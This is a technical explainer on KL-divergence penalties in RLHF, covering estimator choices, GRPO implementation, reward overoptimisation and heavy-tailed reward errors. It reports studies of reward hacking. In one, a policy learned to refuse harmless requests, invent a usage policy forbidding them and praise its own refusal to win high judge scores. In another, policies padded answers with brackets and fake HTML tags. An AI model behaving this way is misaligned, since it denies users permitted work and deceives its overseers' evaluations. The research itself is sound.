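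k3 as a loss doesn't always allow more drift. At β = 0.1 it ends at a reverse KL of 1.81 nats, while the intended optimum is at 2.30. The explanation lies in the factor 1 − π_ref/π, which replaces log(π/π_ref) in the gradient. For a response that the policy has made 100 times as likely as under the reference model, the correct factor is 4.6 and k3's is 0.99. For a response that has become 100 times less likely, the correct factor is −4.6 and k3's is −99. k3 is therefore lenient about new favourites and severe about abandoned responses, and a rare sample of an abandoned response can cause a very large update.

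### What token-level losses leave out

These derivations treat a whole response as one choice, but a language model generates one token at a time. Many implementations compute a KL loss for each token and add up the losses. This approach misses each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens.

Suppose a response begins with X or Y, each with a probability of 0.5 under both the policy and the reference model. The two models agree after X and diverge by 3 nats after Y. The divergence over whole responses is 1.5 nats, and lowering the policy's probability of Y to 0.4 would reduce it to 1.22. But the token-level loss gives no gradient for the first token, because the two models agree at that position.

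The full gradient of the KL penalty multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of that token's log-ratio and all later ones. PPO can account for the later log-ratios when k1 is in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss have the same expected gradient, but they treat the whole response as a single action. If the code squares each token's log-ratio separately, k2 gives the correct gradient only for each token's own divergence.

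### How much the choice matters in experiments

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and rewarded it for matching the correct answer. Using k1 as a loss gave the worst trade-off between reward and divergence at every β. At β = 0.001, k3 as a loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs. They attribute this to the policy staying close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be almost equal, but the penalty may also have been too weak at this β for its form to matter.

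They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL alone, starting far from the target. Using k3 as the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and gradients that included later tokens reduced it faster. This experiment had no reward, so it shows how the penalties behave far from the target but not how they affect a normal RLHF run.

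Liu and colleagues used a much larger β of 0.5 to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems. Training with k1 as a loss was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty. As losses, k2 and k3 both restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference model and gave less variable rewards. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with k1 as a loss eventually drifted further from the reference than the one trained without a penalty, for similar rewards. k3, which restrained the policy less than k2, sometimes reached higher accuracy in the early and middle stages.

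Shah and colleagues ran the widest comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 as a loss, Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of its run at 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

The two remaining configurations were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 as a loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gain from k1 was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%). Shah and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs and could not explain why k1 scored higher. k3 kept the forward KL lower and k1 left the policy's output less varied,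 but neither difference accounts for the better scores.

A shorter Qwen experiment at β = 0.1 supports the view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss gave the best science scores, putting k1 in the reward alone gave the best mathematics scores, and both beat k3 in the loss alone. These results don't show that a penalty is worth using, and among the runs that trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the one without a penalty did best. All these experiments used automatically checked answers rather than a learned model of human preferences, so they test the penalty's gradient more directly than its protection against a faulty reward.

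### Rescaled rewards and one-sided credit

Putting k1 in the reward is a poor default for GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, tried it on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and training collapsed each time. Shah and colleagues had avoided this problem with a method that only subtracts the average reward of the other responses. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group. When every response to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and the division magnifies those differences. Liu and colleagues give an example in which rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 become advantages of −0.87 and +0.87.

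For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the rewards' standard deviation changes the objective from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. This multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the policy solves a problem half the time and about 10 when it solves it 99% of the time. The division also rescales any penalty included in the reward, so β no longer sets a consistent penalty per nat. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate GRPO's advantage from the reward alone, then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onwards.

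Accounting for later tokens did not consistently improve on the usual KL loss. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, it raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 51% to 64% for the 30-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 47% to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Yao and colleagues also argue that k3 is poorly suited to assigning credit to individual tokens. Because k3 is never negative, a sum of future k3 values always counts against the current token, while a sum of k1 values can count for or against it. The evidence for this argument is mixed. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, k3 scored higher than k1 on three of six benchmarks, and subtracting an estimated average from the k3 sum, so that it could be positive or negative, lowered the score on five of the six. Theory also suggests a modest effect, because k1 and k3 have the same average over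 later tokens sampled from the policy. In the exact formula, the one-sidedness of k3 therefore changes the noise but not the expected gradient.

### Which software and recipes are affected?

Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, another open-source training library, as projects that these mistakes might affect. They also point to the published GRPO pseudocode and later papers that borrowed its loss. An affected run that uses k3 still restrains the policy, but with a per-token forward KL instead of the reverse KL in the stated objective.

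Several libraries offer the correct gradient as an option. For verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward. In OpenRLHF, users must choose k1 and leave the separate KL loss switched off. Prime-RL's developers appear to have removed their KL loss. Among published recipes, Liu and colleagues report that ProRL uses k2 as a loss and periodically replaces the reference model. DAPO drops the penalty.

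Developers can also repair k3 as a loss by multiplying it by an importance weight, ω = π/π_old, where π_old is the snapshot that generated the token. The code must differentiate the weight as well as k3. Since ∇ω = ω ∇log π, the gradient is

∇(ω k3) = ω [k3 + 1 − π_ref/π] ∇log π = ω log(π/π_ref) ∇log π.

Weighting the KL loss by ω cancels the π_ref/π terms and leaves the correct gradient for the token's own divergence. This works even when π equals π_old and ω is 1, because the gradient of ω supplies the missing term of the product rule. The gradient still omits the effect on later tokens. Liu and colleagues report that GRPO-style code commonly applies ω to the reward but not to the KL loss.

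### When a different model generates the text

The weight matters most in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that the sampler μ may then be several updates older than the policy π, and that the generation and training software also differ slightly. This mismatch biases the penalty's gradient and sometimes makes the measured KL negative.

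As an extreme case, suppose the reference model generates all the responses while the policy is already at the intended optimum for β = 0.5. Without an importance weight or a baseline, k1 in the reward gives B's logit a gradient of 0.28 instead of 0.49, so the penalty is too weak. k1 as a loss gives a gradient of 0.099 − 0.446 = −0.35, which makes B even more likely and moves the policy further from the reference model. Differentiating k1 amounts to subtracting β from every token's advantage. Wang, Steeves and Liu found that a negative constant of this kind pushes a policy away from its sampler.

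Exact correction is difficult for long responses, because the weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' weights. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the policy than under the sampler, the response's weight is about 21,000. A few such responses can dominate a batch. Practical systems therefore weight tokens separately or skip the correction, which leaves some bias.

A biased penalty can still stabilise training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, and unstable with k1 as a loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH, where k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 as a loss on every test. Periodically resetting the reference model can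 close the gap between runs with and without a penalty, so the KL term isn't the only way to stabilise asynchronous training.

### Anchoring the penalty at the sampler

Zhang proposes KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), which penalises divergence from the sampler instead of from a separate reference model. In its simplest form, the optimal policy is μ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the familiar formula with μ in place of π_ref. Taking logarithms gives an equation for each response:

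β log(π(y)/μ(y)) = r(y) − c, where c = β log Z.

KLPO fits the policy by least squares on the sampler's own responses so that the two sides match. The sampler's probabilities appear only inside a logarithm, so a ratio of 21,000 contributes about 10, and there is no importance weight to clip.

The constant c is as hard to compute as Z, so Zhang replaces it with the sampler's average reward plus β KL(μ‖π). The replacement has the same solution when the model can represent the optimal policy. A token-by-token version uses advantages, which average zero under the sampler, so only the KL between the two next-token distributions remains. The software can compute this KL exactly or estimate it from a few extra token draws. The method then needs only one response per prompt and no reward-predicting network. It still needs accurate records of the sampler's probabilities, and Zhang leaves large-scale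 tests to future work.

KLPO also keeps the policy close to the latest sampler rather than to the original reference model. In the three-response example, one exact step at β = 0.5 from the reference model gives the intended optimum, with A at 0.549. If that policy becomes the next sampler, another step multiplies the odds of B and C against A by e² again, and A falls to 0.14. After five such rounds, A is at 0.0004 and the policy is 2.30 nats from the original reference model, the same result as a single step at β = 0.1. Like PPO's limit on each update, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves overall, so developers who want the policy to stay near the original model need a separate term for that.

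## Does a stronger penalty stop the model from exploiting reward errors?

A large enough KL coefficient β will stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward, because it keeps the policy from changing much. It is harder to determine whether the penalty produces a better model or only has the same effect as stopping training earlier.

A scoring error in the running example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose response C is harmful and has a true reward of −3, but the reward model gives it 3. A and B keep their correct rewards of 0 and 1. The optimal regularised policies are then:

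| β | Reverse KL (nats) | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.198 | 0.95 | −0.24 |
| 0.25 | 6.55 | 0.963 | 2.92 | −2.86 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near β = 1 and then collapses, a pattern known as overoptimisation. A strong penalty avoids the collapse, but no value of β lifts the true reward above 0.18. If the reward model scored C correctly, a β of 0.1 would give a true reward of almost 1.

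### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

Tracing such a curve for a real language model would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

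Let d be the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas:

PPO: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a and b are fitted numbers, and b is unrelated to the penalty weight β. The PPO gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak, whatever the values of a and b. For best-of-n, the factor is 4.

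Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula fits well over most of the range but can't be right near zero KL, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

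### Why the penalty resembles early stopping

Those PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalised runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance from the initial policy as the unpenalised run, but settled at a smaller distance. Stopping the unpenalised run at that distance would therefore have given the same gold reward.

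The penalised runs had a higher proxy reward at a given KL than the unpenalised runs. This is expected, because the optimal regularised policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. But their gold reward was no higher, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider.

A rough calculation shows how β sets the stopping point. In these experiments the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If it equals cd, the penalised objective is cd − βd², which is highest at d = c/(2β). Halving β therefore quadruples the KL at which training settles. With the made-up values a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 1, the results are:

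| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.223 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 0.112 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.056 | 80 | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| 0.028 | 321 | 17.9 | −2.77 |

The best β in this example is 0.112, but a developer couldn't find it from the proxy column alone. That takes an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings of several checkpoints, and a developer with those ratings could simply keep the best checkpoint. A penalty that is too weak also does more harm here than one that is too strong, since halving the best β lowers gold reward by 0.69 and doubling it lowers gold reward by 0.28.

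Gao and colleagues warn that their penalty result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the initial policy, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

### How much divergence can the data support?

If β mainly sets a stopping point, developers need to know where to stop. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the best stopping point to M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

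They first limit what any policy can gain from a KL budget of K nats. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (σ is not the sigmoid here). The first section showed that reward minus β times the KL can never exceed β log Z. For normally distributed rewards, log Z = σ²/(2β²), so a policy within the budget has an average reward of at most

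βK + σ²/(2β).

This bound holds for every positive β and is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can therefore gain at most 4.5 standard deviations of reward, and doubling that limit requires 40 nats.

The comparisons impose another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other response. If a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the top response from about 2pM candidates. The highest of N normally distributed rewards averages at most σ√(2 log N). Putting the two limits together gives

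gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that lets a policy come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when M and K are large, even with noisy labels. The achievable gain therefore grows as √min(log M, K), up to constant factors, and a budget much beyond log(pM) is wasted or harmful.

Extra data helps little because of the logarithm. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by 2.3, so they support at most 2.3 more nats. With p = 1, going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises the useful budget from 12.2 to 14.5 nats. The maximum gain rises by only 9%, from 4.9σ to 5.4σ, and the matching β, σ/√(2K), falls by only 8%. Supporting 5 more nats would take about 150 times as much data.

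To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

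The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, however, the square root fitted the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

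The theory also explains a plateau in the true reward better than a decline. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so divergence beyond the budget neither raises nor lowers the true reward. Real reward models make systematic errors, so the true reward can fall.

A developer also cannot use log M directly as a KL target for PPO. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimal regularised policy, but they did not train a policy. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the gold reward peaked at a KL of 27 nats for PPO and 39 for GRPO. Even with p = 1, a useful budget of 27 nats would require hundreds of billions of comparisons, so much of the divergence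 in such runs evidently does not increase reward.

### A sweep of β against a language-model judge

Developers increasingly use language models to judge responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a KL penalty protects such a judge from exploitation. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses. The smaller judge scored responses without reasoning first and agreed closely with the larger one (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the smaller judge using GRPO, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

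Every policy exploited the training judge in a similar way, and the gold judge's scores deteriorated at every value of β tested. The paper reports that policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01, but a larger β should make high scores harder to reach. "Larger" may be a mistake for "smaller". Until this is clarified, we can't tell from the sweep which penalties were strong enough to limit the training score.

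The conclusion is also limited because the sweep only tested β up to 0.1. GRPO rescales rewards so that advantages are typically around 1. If the code used k3 as a loss, as GRPO implementations commonly do, the penalty's push against a token that has become more common is never stronger than β. A much larger β would have held the policy near its starting point, but it might also have prevented most of the improvement.

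The same project showed that a rising gold score doesn't guarantee rising quality. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against a smaller judge that did reason before scoring, its gold scores became very high. The policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The team inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them followed this strategy. It worked on gpt-oss-120b and also on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the refusals.

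### Resetting the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which lets training continue without removing the penalty. In theory, these resets should do no more than lowering β would, because, as with KLPO, k completed rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty weight of β/k.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference model worked better than keeping it fixed. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained using GRPO with a tuned, fixed reference beat the human-written summaries 62.2% of the time. Resetting the reference every 200 steps raised this to 78.1%. Resets also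 helped a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

To check the theory, Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed β of 0.06 with reference-model resets at a β of 0.3, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Lowering β each round while keeping the original reference model also helped, though less than resetting did. Runs with similar proxy rewards can therefore have different true rewards, depending on the path that training takes.

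### Penalising steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets lead training towards flat maxima of the proxy reward, where small changes to the model's parameters barely change its score. During each round of their summarisation runs, the gradient of the expected reward spiked and then shrank. As it shrank, the maximum became flatter and the reward model's errors on the policy's responses declined.

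Gradient regularisation aims for flat maxima directly, by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Penalising large gradients favours flat maxima in the space of the model's parameters.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses really do have similar quality, a large difference between their proxy rewards must be an error. Fewer such pairs therefore mean one less source of error.

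Gradient regularisation should keep the policy away from errors such as a judge giving a wrong answer full marks because of a few extra brackets. However, the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The argument also doesn't cover flat errors, such as a reward model favouring a wrong answer however the policy phrases it, and gradient regularisation could even steer training towards these.

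In practice, the code computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The optimiser uses the difference between the two gradients to move towards flatter regions. In one set of mathematics experiments, this raised the policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

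Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods using Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are the percentage of wins against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K.

| Task and policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets with KL | Gradient regularisation |
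|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with model judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |
| GSM8K with answer check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with answer check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |

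The penalty helped most when the reward was easy to exploit. The model judge for GSM8K had only 1.5 billion parameters, and although it was given the correct answer, policies learned to raise its scores by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Without a penalty, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, whereas with one it rose to 55.5%. When a rule checked the answers instead, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points. The team did not tune β for these mathematics runs, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

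The AlpacaFarm results suggest that a KL penalty does more than act as a form of early stopping. Every method used early stopping, yet adding a KL penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points. Part of that gain may come from tuning, since the team tried up to five values of β and the runs without a penalty had no β to tune. Even so, the gain is evidence that the finding of Gao and colleagues doesn't hold in every setup.

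Gradient regularisation didn't always perform best. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three different supervised models and reward models. With the most accurate reward model, resets won 42.4% of comparisons, compared with 40.2% for gradient regularisation and 38.5% for the ordinary penalty. With the other two reward models, gradient regularisation came first and resets came last. This fits the theory, because an accurate reward model has fewer sharp errors for the policy to avoid, but three runs are too few to establish the pattern.

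### Does a smaller region help if the reward is still wrong?

A KL penalty does not correct the reward, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* treats it only as a last resort. In the example at the start of this section, a stronger penalty makes C rarer but never makes the policy prefer A to C for the right reason. It also limits how often the policy chooses B, which the reward model scores correctly.

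But limiting the damage is still useful, and the same paper gives a bound on the average size of the reward error, h(y) = |proxy reward − true reward|, over the policy's responses. For every positive λ,

E_π[h] ≤ (1/λ) [KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λh)]].

The last term depends only on the reference model, so only the KL term in the bound grows as the policy moves away from that model. In the example, the error is 6 for C and zero for A and B. At β = 1 the policy's KL is 0.10 nats, and the best choice of λ guarantees an average error of at most 0.23, compared with an actual average of 0.10. The guarantee weakens quickly when the reference model occasionally produces responses with very large errors, and for heavy-tailed errors the last term can be infinite.

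The paper's own remedy changes the reward. For each prompt, it considers all reward functions within some distance of the proxy and calculates how far the policy could fall short of the best policy under any of them. In training, this becomes a bonus for responses that score well but have little probability under the current policy. The KL still matters because the method allows for larger reward errors as the policy moves away from the reference model. Averaged over five runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this remedy, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. None of these runs had an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that the remedy beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

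Developers can also repair the reward by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. If they split a PPO run into k equal steps of d/k and train a new reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the gold reward will rise by a further bd log k. With the made-up values above, four rounds would add 2.5 to a peak gold reward of 1.79. That estimate assumes a and b stay the same from round to round and the distances add up. The formula must also fail when the steps become very small.

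### How developers choose β

One approach is to choose a target divergence and let the code find β. Ziegler and colleagues did this for their style experiments. After each batch, their controller computed the relative error

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

and then updated the weight:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2% per update and takes 35 updates to double. The controller can therefore correct steady drift but can't stop a sudden jump. A KL target doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but the developer still has to guess the KL at which the true reward peaks, which depends on the quality of the reward model.

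The alternative is to fix β, usually at a small value. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT. They also tried larger values to reverse the model's losses on standard tests, but the reward dropped substantially and the scores on two reading-comprehension tests never fully recovered. For AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues searched between 0.03 and 0.15 with a fixed reference model and between 0.2 and 0.5 with resets, which allow a stronger penalty in each round. These values don't transfer directly between projects because reward scales differ.

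Many recent training recipes drop the KL penalty, mostly where software can check the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 reports on Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 describe training without it, while Moonshot AI kept it for Kimi K2. Ackermann and colleagues' own results with answer checks support dropping the penalty, but their results with a weak judge show that dropping it is risky when the reward is a learned model.

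Some researchers now omit the KL penalty. In work at Meta, Liu and colleagues trained policies against language-model judges without a penalty by default because they had seen no benefit from one. But according to Lambert, the penalty is still the most popular option. The choice depends more on how easily a policy can exploit errors in the reward than on any agreed value of β.

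## Can a policy stay close to the reference and still behave badly?

KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so a policy can make a rare response far more common without moving far from the reference overall. In the three-response example, if a policy answers C a tenth of the time and keeps A and B in their old proportions, C is 100 times as common as under the reference model, but the divergence is 0.37 nats. The intended optimum at β = 0.5 has a larger divergence, 0.41 nats.

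Researchers have used this weakness to make two arguments against relying on the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reward errors that are occasionally enormous. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study reference models that imitate people but can't rule out behaviour those people would never show.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

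Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the reference model's responses produce very large values. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Power laws such as x^(−2) are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

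Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Their proof picks a threshold t and raises the chance of a score above t from q, its value under the reference model, to p = c/t. Each of those scores is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. If the policy changes nothing else except to scale down the remaining responses, its divergence is

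p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For large t, the divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q). If the tail is heavy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero while the gain stays at c.

If the reward for a reference model's response exceeds t with probability t^(−2), the model scores above 10,000 once in 100 million responses. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats from the reference. The table repeats the calculation with a threshold of a million and, for comparison, with an exponential tail, e^(−t).

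| Threshold t | Policy's chance of exceeding t | Gain in average reward, at least about | KL with tail t^(−2) | KL with tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0105 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00015 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 1,000 |

With the exponential tail, each unit of reward gained adds about one nat of KL divergence at any threshold. With the power law, the KL divergence added per unit falls towards zero as the threshold rises, so no positive β is large enough to stop the policy from pushing the reward higher. The sum Z from the first section is infinite at every positive β, and the objective has no maximum.

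The same construction works for language models. The policy multiplies the probability of every response scoring above t by one factor and that of every other response by another. Because the factors depend only on the score, the divergence between the response distributions equals the divergence between the score distributions. Such a policy exists because a model that generates one token at a time can represent any distribution over complete responses.

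### What happens to the true reward?

If the true reward is light-tailed, a small divergence can change the average true reward only slightly. Kwa and colleagues combine this with the result for heavy tails to show that, as the divergence approaches zero, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

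"Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing and leaves the policy about as good as the reference model. For the policy to do real harm at a tiny divergence, the true reward would also need a heavy lower tail. If the responses scoring above 10,000 also had true rewards below −10,000, the policy in the first row of the table would lower the average true reward by at least about 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence makes this easy to see, because exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into a factor for each. The policy therefore favours truly good responses exactly as it would without the error, and spends the rest of its divergence on the error. For instance, let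 both be normal with variance 1. At β = 0.5 the true reward rises by 2 standard deviations at a cost of 4 nats, whereas a perfect proxy would have raised it by 2.8 for the same cost. (The tails do have to be thinner than exponential, as a normal distribution's are, or Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption. Suppose the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the error is zero except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push the average true reward above 1. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, state that the average tends to 0, but it tends to 1 because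 responses with a true reward near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score.

Correlated errors can also make the true reward fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a normal true reward with variance a and a normal error with variance b and covariance c. If we keep only responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold m, the average true reward is about

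m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When the true reward varies more than the error, a + c is always positive and the true reward keeps rising. Otherwise, the true reward can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of proxy reward lowers the true reward by 0.25, and the exponential formula for the optimal regularised policy gives the same ratio. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that this general kind of dependence between error and true reward explains the overoptimisation that Gao's team measured.

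Dependence between the error and the true reward also makes heavy tails worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by making large errors most likely when the true reward is close to zero, its minimum. With an error tail of t^(−2), selecting responses that score above 100 lowers the average true reward from 1 to about 0.0001.

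### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other the Llama-based Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the overall pattern was also consistent with a light one.

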